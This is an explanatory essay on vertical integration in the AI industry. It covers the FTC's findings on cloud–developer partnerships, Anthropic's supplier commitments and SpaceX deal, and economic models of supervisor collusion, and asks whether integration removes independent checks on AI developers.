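# Vertical integration of AI developers and the loss of independent checkpoints

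## What the layers of AI development are and where outsiders can check them

A company is vertically integrated when it controls several successive stages of production, through ownership or contracts that work much like ownership. A car maker integrates vertically when it buys a tyre factory or opens its own showrooms. In artificial intelligence (AI), the stages run from the chips that do the computing to the chatbot or software agent a customer uses, and several of the largest companies now work at more than one stage.

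When different companies run these stages, each learns something about the others' business by dealing with them. A supplier, tester or customer may notice a problem and raise it. When one company runs both stages, that information stays inside the company. Critics of integration in AI worry that failures of powerful systems will then go unseen or unreported. Defenders answer that a company that controls the whole process can trace a fault from end to end and correct it without asking anyone's permission.

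AI development has five layers. Chip companies design and manufacture the processors. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, run the processors in data centres and rent out the computing power. Developers, or labs, train the models. Deployers turn the models into products that people and businesses use. Evaluators test the models, or the developers' safety practices, for faults and dangers.

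In practice, the layers are less separate than a list suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links between about 9,700 organisations, which they describe as a network more than a chain. One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, conducts research, supplies models to other businesses and runs ChatGPT. User data often flows back to developers, who use it to improve their models.

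### One model, from training run to customer

A developer that wants to train a frontier model, one meant to match or beat the most capable in existence, needs tens of thousands of AI accelerators. These are chips designed for the arithmetic that training repeats on a huge scale. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and others, such as TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. The supplier knows how many chips each customer bought and can estimate from that how large a training run the customer could attempt, but it learns little about what the customer does with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses ways to learn more. A secure module in the hardware could produce evidence of the computation that ran on it, or the developer could save model snapshots during training as a transcript for later inspection. Readings from the chips would give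 an inspector more confidence that a report came from the machines in question.

Many developers rent their computing power, which gives the cloud provider a closer view than the chip supplier has. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running. From these it could probably tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and work out how much computing each used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it could not confirm what data went into the model or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test. So a provider might well notice a training run ten times larger than the one a developer had declared to a government, but it would not notice that the resulting model deceives its testers.

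Compute providers may fail to detect AI training when a customer disguises it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can accurately distinguish AI training from other work when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise what they are doing. Accuracy drops when a developer spreads its training over several providers. A provider that becomes suspicious can cut the customer off, but the customer can then divide its work among other providers or move it to other countries.

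The same data centres often run the model after release. Providers could in principle check identities and keep records at that stage too, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that training customers are few, large and easy to identify, whereas requests to a finished model are small and numerous, and other programs generate many of them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with techniques that protect customers' privacy.

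Outside evaluators, organisations that are not part of the developer, test a model between training and release. They can observe how the model behaves, which a cloud provider cannot, but they depend on the developer for the data, logs and model access they need. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. They also say each finding should apply only to the version and setting examined, since a later update or a different use can change the risks.

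A business customer then builds the model into its own product, such as a system that sorts job applications, and sees how it performs in daily work. If it performs badly, the customer has few means of making the developer respond. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications built on language models, places the developer outside the customer's authority. The customer can choose another model, or rely on its contract or any legal duties the developer has. Kalkar and colleagues add that such customers rarely have the information they need from the developer to test the model properly in their own setting. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that changing models can also be expensive once a business has adapted its data, working methods and staff training to one supplier. The replacement may also run on the same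 cloud or the same make of chip.

An insurer may cover the customer or the developer against damage that the model causes. It can question the applicant before it writes the policy, and it sees any claims afterwards. Because it pays for the damage, it has a direct reason to look for problems, and it can raise its price or refuse cover. But before the first claim, it knows mainly what the applicant chose to disclose.

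A government can demand information at any of these handovers and penalize companies that don't provide it. In practice, as Heim and colleagues point out, officials often depend on what AI companies report about themselves. They propose requiring cloud providers to keep records and verify customers' activities, much as airlines must verify passengers' identities and banks must keep records under money-laundering rules. The requirement would apply even where the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same company, so that a developer could not escape it by calling its computing internal. The records would then still exist, but it is less clear that they would provide an independent check, because the company keeping them would also be the one being checked.

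### Degrees of integration

The ties between companies at different layers vary in strength. Under full ownership, one management controls both businesses and decides what information leaves the company. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power and trains models. A minority stake gives the investor a share of the gains, and sometimes voting or board rights, but not control. An exclusive contract commits a company to a single supplier or buyer for something important, even if neither owns shares in the other. In an ordinary supply deal, the companies agree on price and terms, and either can go elsewhere when the contract ends.

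*On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) classes minority stakes and exclusive contracts for key inputs as "quasi-integration", and finds that strategic partnerships of this kind are widespread between labs and cloud companies. Of the 25 leading companies it surveyed, nine worked at more than one of the stages from lithography (printing circuits onto silicon) to model development.

Competition law uses slightly different categories. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy, and full legal control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) shows how hard it can be to classify a relationship this way. After investigating for some fifteen months, the regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and acknowledged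 that there is no "bright line" between the two. It considered Microsoft's supply of computing power as a possible source of control, along with its investment and its rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for computing was a factor in the decision. A supply contract can therefore matter as much as a shareholding when the buyer has no alternative supplier.

Two companies may also have several ties at once, and the public record of them is patchy. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus of the developer Anthropic with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator that year. It found eighteen ties, counting Google's shareholding and cloud contract separately. Both sides named the tie in only four cases.

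### When a check counts as independent

A party outside the developer provides an independent checkpoint if it can see a failure, can act on it or report it to someone who can, and does not lose by doing so. A chip supplier that hears nothing more after shipping its chips cannot see a failure. An evaluator whose contract forbids publication may see one but be unable to warn anyone except the developer.

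Separate ownership of the layers is not enough to create an independent checkpoint, because an outsider can still lose money by acting as a check. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic had committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing capacity, owed whether or not it uses the capacity. The providers are paid only as they deliver it. A provider that stopped serving Anthropic over a safety concern would therefore put its own income at risk, even if it held no shares in the company.

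Engineers have more exact terms for this. The current edition of the engineering standard IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) covers verification, which checks that a product matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it does the job its users need. When a separate team does this work, engineers distinguish its technical, managerial and financial independence. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, defines each of them.

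Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools or, where that is impractical, run extra tests on the shared ones, because a faulty shared tool could hide the same error from both teams. Managerial independence requires the checking team to sit in a separate organisation from the one that builds the system. The team chooses what to examine, how and when, and ideally reports its findings to the developers and their managers at the same time. Financial independence requires someone outside the development organisation to control the budget, so that the developers cannot cut off funding for an unwelcome inquiry.

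A team can have one kind of independence without another. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but part of its money came from the programme. The US Navy went further with the software for its Trident submarines, having one naval laboratory write the code and a separate one check it. NASA's *SWE-141* now requires the checking organisation to be independent in all three respects and bars it from belonging to a company associated with the developer.

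The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the farther a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings reached them. A team that works alongside the developers and reports to the same managers gives the quickest feedback, but the committee wrote that such a team "can only barely be thought of as independent", since it may come to approve the group's mistakes without realising it. The committee called this arrangement "embedded". In AI, an embedded evaluator is instead an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The evaluator has a separate employer but is under some of the same social pressure.

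### The question, and why finance is the comparison

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital case that shows why the effect of integration is uncertain. One company's software transcribes doctors' speech. An update makes it less accurate on certain medical terms spoken in certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, which another company's model uses to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. That model starts to miss patients in danger, and several hospitals drop it, although the fault is in the transcription software.

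If one company owned the whole system, it could introduce updates in stages, watch the results and reverse the changes on its own authority. Hospitals would see none of this unless a regulator required it, and the company would have little reason to admit fault. If every part belonged to a different company, the hospital could easily replace the sepsis model, but the replacement would read the same corrupted records, and the two software companies might not know about each other. Hopkins and colleagues find that visibility is best when one company supplies the models and another runs the records system. The records company can then see both model changes and patient outcomes, though it may have no power over the models. The case is a thought experiment, not based on interviews or fieldwork, but it shows that dividing a system among companies can disperse knowledge as well as protect it.

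The question is therefore whether integration of AI developers removes checkpoints that would otherwise have caught failures. It may not, since cloud and chip suppliers may never have seen enough to matter, or may have seen it and kept quiet to protect the contract. The integrated company's own staff may also find the same failures earlier and act on them. Nothing is lost by ending a separation that never caught a failure, and two functions having once belonged to different companies does not show that either company was checking the other.

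Finance offers a longer record to test this against, because lawmakers and regulators decided long ago who may hold, trade and verify the same assets. A custodian is a firm that holds assets for their owner, separately from whoever manages them. A prime broker is a bank or broker that lends to hedge funds, executes and settles their trades, and often holds their assets too.

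## Which layers each company now controls

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design AI chips, rent out computing power, train models and sell products built on them. Meta does much the same, but keeps its computing power mainly for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nvidia cover fewer layers with their own businesses and reach the rest through contracts and shareholdings. As of December 2026 their positions were roughly these:

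| Company | Chips | Computing power | Models | Products and distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs its own (TPUs) | Google Cloud | Gemini; shares in Anthropic | Search, Android; sells its own and others' models through Vertex AI |
| Microsoft | Designs some of its own (Maia) | Azure | Its own models; a licence from OpenAI; shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Copilot, Windows; sells others' models through Azure |
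| Amazon | Designs its own (Trainium) | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nova; shares in Anthropic and OpenAI | Alexa; sells its own and others' models through Bedrock |
| OpenAI | Developing a chip with Broadcom | Rents from several providers; building sites with partners | GPT | ChatGPT; direct sales to businesses |
| Anthropic | Leases chips from Broadcom | Rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX; starting its own sites | Claude | Claude apps; direct sales and cloud marketplaces |
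| SpaceX, with xAI | Buys from Nvidia | Owns the Colossus data centres and rents out capacity | Grok | Grok, the social network X |
| Meta | Designs some of its own (MTIA) | Its own data centres | Llama, Muse | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Nvidia | Designs the most widely used AI chips | Shares in cloud companies such as CoreWeave | Nemotron; shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Sells mainly to other companies |

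All of these companies work at the evaluation layer to some extent, because they test their own models. Two have also bought into testing businesses. Meta paid about $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which labels training data and publishes model rankings. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software probes AI applications for security flaws. A customer who uses Scale's rankings to judge a Meta model, or Promptfoo to probe an OpenAI one, now relies on a company with a financial tie to the developer.

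Most of the contracts that would show how much influence comes with the shareholdings in the table are confidential, though a US regulator has read some of them.

### What the FTC found in three partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It acted under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand documents and written answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied material until September 2024. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google have with Anthropic.

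According to public reports the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. In return, the cloud companies received shares or rights to profits, along with part of the developers' revenue. In internal documents, some of the companies considered the possibility that a cloud provider might one day buy its partner outright, while others were less enthusiastic about the idea.

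Investors without votes could still influence developers. At least one agreement let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and for more than three years one person sat on both companies' boards. When Microsoft gave up the observer seat, a company spokesperson said it would keep receiving information from OpenAI and regular stakeholder meetings would support collaboration on safety and security.

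The agreements also limited where developers could take their business. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and could not reserve a substantially better version for its direct customers. A clause like this gives the cloud company each new model by the day of release, so the company could in principle examine it. But the company wanted the clause to protect its sales, and holding a model back over a safety concern would delay those sales.

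Much of the invested money returned to the investor, because the developers promised to spend a large part of it on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. The FTC's staff call this circular spending. The documents suggested that several of the companies linked the investment to the cloud contract, although one had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the two. One cloud provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. In another document, a provider reasoned that it had little to lose, since it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the developer ran out of money.

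The cloud companies also learned far more about the models than an ordinary provider could from billing records and hardware readings. FTC staff found that these companies could obtain model specifications, development methods, and testing and deployment processes. In some cases they had the right to test or commercialise the technology. They received financial results and customer usage figures, and the agreements could allow the companies to place engineers inside one another's businesses. One cloud company, which the FTC does not name, called the information a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

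A close partner may therefore be better placed to notice a failure than a supplier that only rents out machines. But the partner also has more to lose by announcing one, since it owns part of the developer and shares in its revenue. The people receiving the information may not be looking for hazards. In the documents FTC staff quote, cloud companies wanted it to plan data centres and learn to build better models of their own. The FTC left open how each cloud company shares such information among its cloud, investment and model-building divisions.

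The staff anonymised much of what they found to protect trade secrets, so they often write that "at least one" partnership included a right without naming the partnership. They studied competition and did not ask whether any of these rights had helped or hindered safety. They reached no conclusion about illegal conduct, and their report does not necessarily represent the Commission's views. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman days later, concurred in part and dissented in part.

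### Microsoft and OpenAI after exclusivity

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It remained the only cloud company that could offer OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build the models into their own software.

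When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company, a stake the two valued at roughly $135 billion. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) still listed that purchase as planned a year later.

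The October terms also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use. Those rights would last until 2030 or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Few outsiders have any access to a developer's unreleased models. Microsoft had access as a business partner and part-owner. Its known rights were commercial, apart from the Deployment Safety Board, through which the two companies jointly reviewed releases.

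The next amendment, in April 2026, made Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive. Microsoft announced that the licence would run through 2032 and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's products still come to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, up to a fixed total. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google. The amendment allowed OpenAI to sell its full range of models there too.

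OpenAI can now leave Microsoft more easily, but Microsoft would lose substantial revenue if it did. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, or from search and advertising. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that attributed about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

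Other suppliers have also become shareholders. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon would invest $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now all have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two rivals might care less if one of them gets bad publicity, because customers may move to the other. But a failure that scared customers away from AI in general would hurt both stakes.

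### Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders

The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026 for its stock-market listing contains the fullest public account of any developer's dependence on its suppliers. The company listed in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The minimum sums that Anthropic owes its three main cloud providers are far larger than those in the FTC's report. Sean gives them as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. How much a supplier would suffer from losing this business depends on the supplier's own size. Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter on AI and market structure, divided the yearly value of each commitment by the supplier's revenue:

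| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 63% |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | 39% |

The percentages compare partly future payments with the suppliers' existing revenue, so they will fall for any supplier that grows quickly. For Nscale, a young data-centre company, the yearly commitment is about 23 times its revenue. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could lose Anthropic as a customer without much damage, but the smaller suppliers would be in serious trouble.

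Shareholdings increase companies' financial dependence on AI developers, most of all Amazon's. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. A 10% fall in that valuation would cost Amazon about $24 billion on paper. Such changes affect Amazon's reported results. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. So although Anthropic is a minor customer for Amazon, Amazon has a great deal to lose from bad news about it.

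Neither Amazon nor Google can outvote Anthropic's founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic's strategic partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board.

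The size of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic is less clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Anthropic expected them to hold after its listing, but Cape Fear Advisors report that the contracts cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%. Amazon's projected stake exceeds its cap, so the two figures may count shares differently.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing capacity, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its relationship with these suppliers is "multifaceted and complex" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They could put their own computing needs first when capacity is short, and could use what they learn about Anthropic's business to plan their own.

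Cloud companies are also intermediaries between Anthropic and many of its customers. When a customer buys through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer and passes the money to Anthropic after deducting fees. EconoTimes reports that these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and were 44% in the first nine months of 2026.

Some of the funding Anthropic gets from its suppliers depends on how fast the company grows. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts attached to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent, with 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it comes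 due. For a developer with this kind of funding, delaying a product for safety reasons could also delay the money. How likely this is for Anthropic depends on how high the revenue targets are, which the published contracts don't disclose.

Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments vary widely. Forlini counts $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. Fortune put the figure at about $895 billion in November, after Anthropic had amended the filing. Not all of the commitments are firm. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, find that $213.8 billion depends on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or falls under contracts with termination rights.

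### SpaceX as landlord and competitor

SpaceX entered the AI business in February 2026 by taking over xAI, the developer of the Grok models. It has since agreed to merge with the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. SpaceX now trains models, sells them to users and owns the Colossus data centres, which run on Nvidia's chips. Since May it has rented a large part of its computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google, a SpaceX shareholder since 2015, also rents computing power from it.

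*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how the two companies described their deal to the US securities regulator. In June, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 processors, and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Either company could still leave on 90 days' notice, but neither could give that notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

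These terms make it hard to say how free SpaceX would be to act against its customer. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX said that a client it calls "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of its revenue, and Bloomberg has identified that client as Anthropic. Yet SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could "easily" find other users for the capacity because computing power for frontier AI was so scarce. If so, it could drop Anthropic over a safety concern and lose little. But SpaceX was arguing for keeping the contracts out of its public filings, so it had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic.

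Most suppliers are tempted to keep quiet about a customer's failures, but SpaceX is also Anthropic's rival and might gain if Claude's customers switched to Grok. Outsiders would therefore have reason to doubt an accusation from SpaceX unless it came with evidence they could check.

### Chip makers as investors, developers as builders

Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies in this market and invests in many of them. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud, to be run on Nvidia's chips. Part of Nvidia's investment could therefore return to it as sales, much like the circular spending that FTC staff found among cloud companies. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, instead offered a customer a stake in itself. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI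 the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company. OpenAI gains this right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

Developers are also moving into their suppliers' business. OpenAI is designing a chip with Broadcom. The FTC's staff found that the cloud partnerships they examined included plans to design chips to suit the developers' models. Anthropic has begun a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that under it, partners will secure land and electricity and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic wants to rely less on its competitors and expects to save money over time.

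Anthropic Direct may reduce what outsiders can see. A landlord that supplies the building and power would presumably know how much electricity the machines use, but might learn even less than a cloud provider about what they are running. How much the landlord learns will depend on who operates the equipment day to day.

### Whether integration is rising

Integration, in the sense of one management controlling several layers, has risen, but less than the size of these deals suggests. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is a clear example of the increase. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, however, were already designing chips, running clouds and training models when the FTC began its study, and none of them has bought OpenAI or Anthropic.

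Exclusive ties between AI developers and cloud companies have weakened. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud until January 2025 and can now sell through any provider. Anthropic buys computing from all three big cloud companies and from SpaceX. Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years on software that moves its work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A developer with several suppliers can replace one that treats it badly.

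Financial dependence has grown over the same period. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about 27 times the $4 billion in the FTC's report, and its commitment to Google is about 40 times the $3 billion there. The contracts may differ in length, so the yearly increase could be smaller. Cross-ownership has also spread, and three of the largest suppliers now invest in the two leading independent developers.

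The end of exclusivity has mixed effects on outside checks. A sole provider sees nearly all of a developer's computing, and the developer has to take its objections seriously. But the provider may depend so heavily on that one large customer that it would rather not examine its work. Microsoft probably saw more of OpenAI's work in 2023 than any single supplier sees of Anthropic's today, but it was also OpenAI's largest investor.

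### What the documents leave out

The filings show how much Anthropic must spend, which shares carry votes and when the SpaceX contracts can end, but they are less clear about the ties between the companies. Alphabet's filings refer only to "a private company", and Broadcom's quarterly report to "our customer". Cape Fear Advisors point out that Amazon and Google are missing from Anthropic's list of major shareholders and related parties because it covers holders of voting shares, and theirs carry no votes. Companies can also disagree about the value of the same asset. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

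US rules let a company black out contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rijo found that the terms blacked out in Anthropic's exhibits include chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Chip prices matter little for safety, but the revenue targets matter more because they would show how much pressure Anthropic is under to grow.

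The contracts most useful for judging oversight may be missing from the exhibits. Those that Rijo lists include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and a chip lease, but no cloud service contract. A cloud service contract would normally cover whether a provider may inspect a developer's work, suspend service over a safety concern or tell a regulator what it has seen.

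## When separating functions catches more failures, in theory

Even if a contract let a cloud provider inspect a developer's work and warn a regulator, the provider might still keep quiet. Economists have modeled situations in which a checker can gain by hiding what it finds, and their models give reasons to separate the checker from the party it checks. Older economic theory gives reasons to put both in one company, where the checker can see more and get faults corrected sooner.

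### Why a supervisor hides bad news

The French economist Jean Tirole published the standard model in 1986. The working-paper version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), describes an organisation with three levels. An agent does the work, an owner wants it done well, and a supervisor watches the agent for the owner. In one example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer takes a sample, counts the faulty parts and reports the number.

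If the owner can see every payment among the three, the owner can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report says. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the worker's pay can depend on the count.

This stops working when the worker can secretly reward the engineer. A bad report costs the worker money, so the worker will offer the engineer some of that money for a good one, and a fixed wage gives the engineer no reason to refuse. If the owner has no other information about quality, the reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the owner can later observe something related to quality, such as breakdowns, the engineer's pay can depend on that.

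The secret reward is usually something other than money, because money leaves evidence. Tirole mentions workers who spare a friendly foreman any unrest, and defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with. At an AI developer, the reward might be a promotion, or just good relations with colleagues who want the release to be on time. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to a supervisor who accepts a reward for not looking in the first place.

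### What honesty costs

The owner can prevent such deals by paying the supervisor for bad news. Laffont (1997), in *Collusion et information asymétrique*, reduces Tirole's published model to one condition. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of a problem and sometimes finds nothing, so a dishonest supervisor can always pretend to have found nothing. To prevent this, the owner must offer a reward that satisfies:

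reward for reporting ≥ stake ÷ transaction cost

The stake is what the agent gains if the supervisor keeps quiet. The transaction cost is how much the agent must spend to give the supervisor a secret benefit worth one dollar. Suppose that hiding a fault saves a product team $10 million. The reward must be at least $5 million if a dollar of benefit costs the team $2 to deliver, and at least $8 million if it costs $1.25. The owner can pay the reward, reduce the stake or make secret deals more expensive.

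Working together for a long time makes secret deals easier to sustain. No court will enforce these deals, so the parties have to trust each other. People who expect to work together for years can return favours and punish a colleague who breaks a promise. Tirole concludes that information may be more distorted in integrated organisations than in separate ones. This would explain why some organisations rotate their managers and others hire consultants, who are expensive and often see less but have few ties to the people they assess.

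Tirole defines vertical integration as a long-run relationship, regardless of who owns the businesses. By that definition, a cloud provider that depends on one developer for years is partly integrated with it, and so is an outside evaluator who relies on it for repeat work. But a company can make its own staff more independent by rotating them between teams.

The model assumes that the owner wants the truth, as a company's board would if it suspected its engineers of hiding faults. But if the public or a regulator needs the information, the developer is the agent, and its safety team is a supervisor on the agent's payroll. The developer can then discourage bad news without secret favours, because it already decides the team's pay, promotions and budget. Each dollar of reward costs the developer about a dollar, so a regulator that wanted to pay the team to report honestly would have to offer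 nearly as much as the team's silence is worth to the developer.

Owners can also limit what supervisors decide. Tirole argues that organisations become bureaucratic partly because a fixed rule is easier to enforce than an honest judgement. For example, a rule that every serious incident must go to a regulator would leave a safety manager less room to call one minor, though it would not help with faults that nobody had recorded.

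### Adding an outside auditor

A company can combine internal and external checks. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who can use two kinds of auditor to check a manager who knows more about the business than they do. Internal auditors cost nothing extra but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are expensive but never collude. The best contract may use both, with the internal auditor doing the routine work and the external auditor sent in at random. Shareholders then avoid paying for a full external audit every time, and neither the internal auditor nor the manager can be sure that a deal between them will stay hidden.

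For an AI developer, this might mean that an internal team tests every model and an outside team repeats the tests on a few without warning. A developer that knows in advance which models the outside team will examine can test those honestly and keep quiet about faults in the rest.

Heavier punishment cannot simply replace outside audits. Kofman and Lawarree find that raising the manager's penalty also raises the bribe the manager would be willing to pay, so keeping the auditor honest costs more. Similarly, a large fine for releasing a dangerous model would give the developer more reason to be careful, but it could also give the developer more reason to keep its testers quiet once something had gone wrong.

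Khalil and Lawarree (2006) study an owner who cannot commit in advance to carrying out audits. An auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can then be completely useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud. Preventing collusion is still expensive when some auditors are honest but the owner cannot tell which. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree 1996), the owner would have to reward all auditors for refusing bribes that only the dishonest ones would accept.

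### Dividing the work among regulators

Separation can help even when none of the checkers is fully trustworthy. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, consider regulators who might all favour the company they supervise. If each regulator monitors a different part of the business, each has only partial information and doesn't know exactly what its silence is worth to the company. This makes it harder to strike an efficient secret deal. Competition between the regulators also makes it cheaper to keep them honest. The result holds as long as the regulators offer only deals that the company would accept whatever its private circumstances.

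Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, apply a similar idea to accidents. A company can save money by skimping on safety. An inspector may examine the company before any accident, and an investigator may examine it afterwards. If one agency does both jobs, the company can promise it a bribe payable whatever happens later. If separate agencies do them, a successful accident investigation will also uncover any bribe to the inspector, so the company can pay the inspector only if there is no accident or the investigation fails.

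The company is willing to spend the same amount on average, but it must now make fewer and larger payments. Hiriart and colleagues assume that larger bribes lose a greater share of their value because they are harder to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a bribe of *b* million dollars is worth *b* − *b*²/10 million to the person who receives it. A bribe of $4 million, which a single agency always receives, is then worth $2.4 million. If the company can pay in only 80% of cases, it can offer $5 million each time for the same average cost. Each bribe is worth $2.5 million to the recipient, or $2 million on average across all cases. The reward needed to keep the inspector honest therefore falls from $2.4 million to $2 million.

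In this model, investigating accidents is worthwhile only because the inspector might be corrupt. If all monitors were honest, the investigation would come too late to influence the company and would waste money. Outside the model, an investigation may also reveal how to prevent the next accident.

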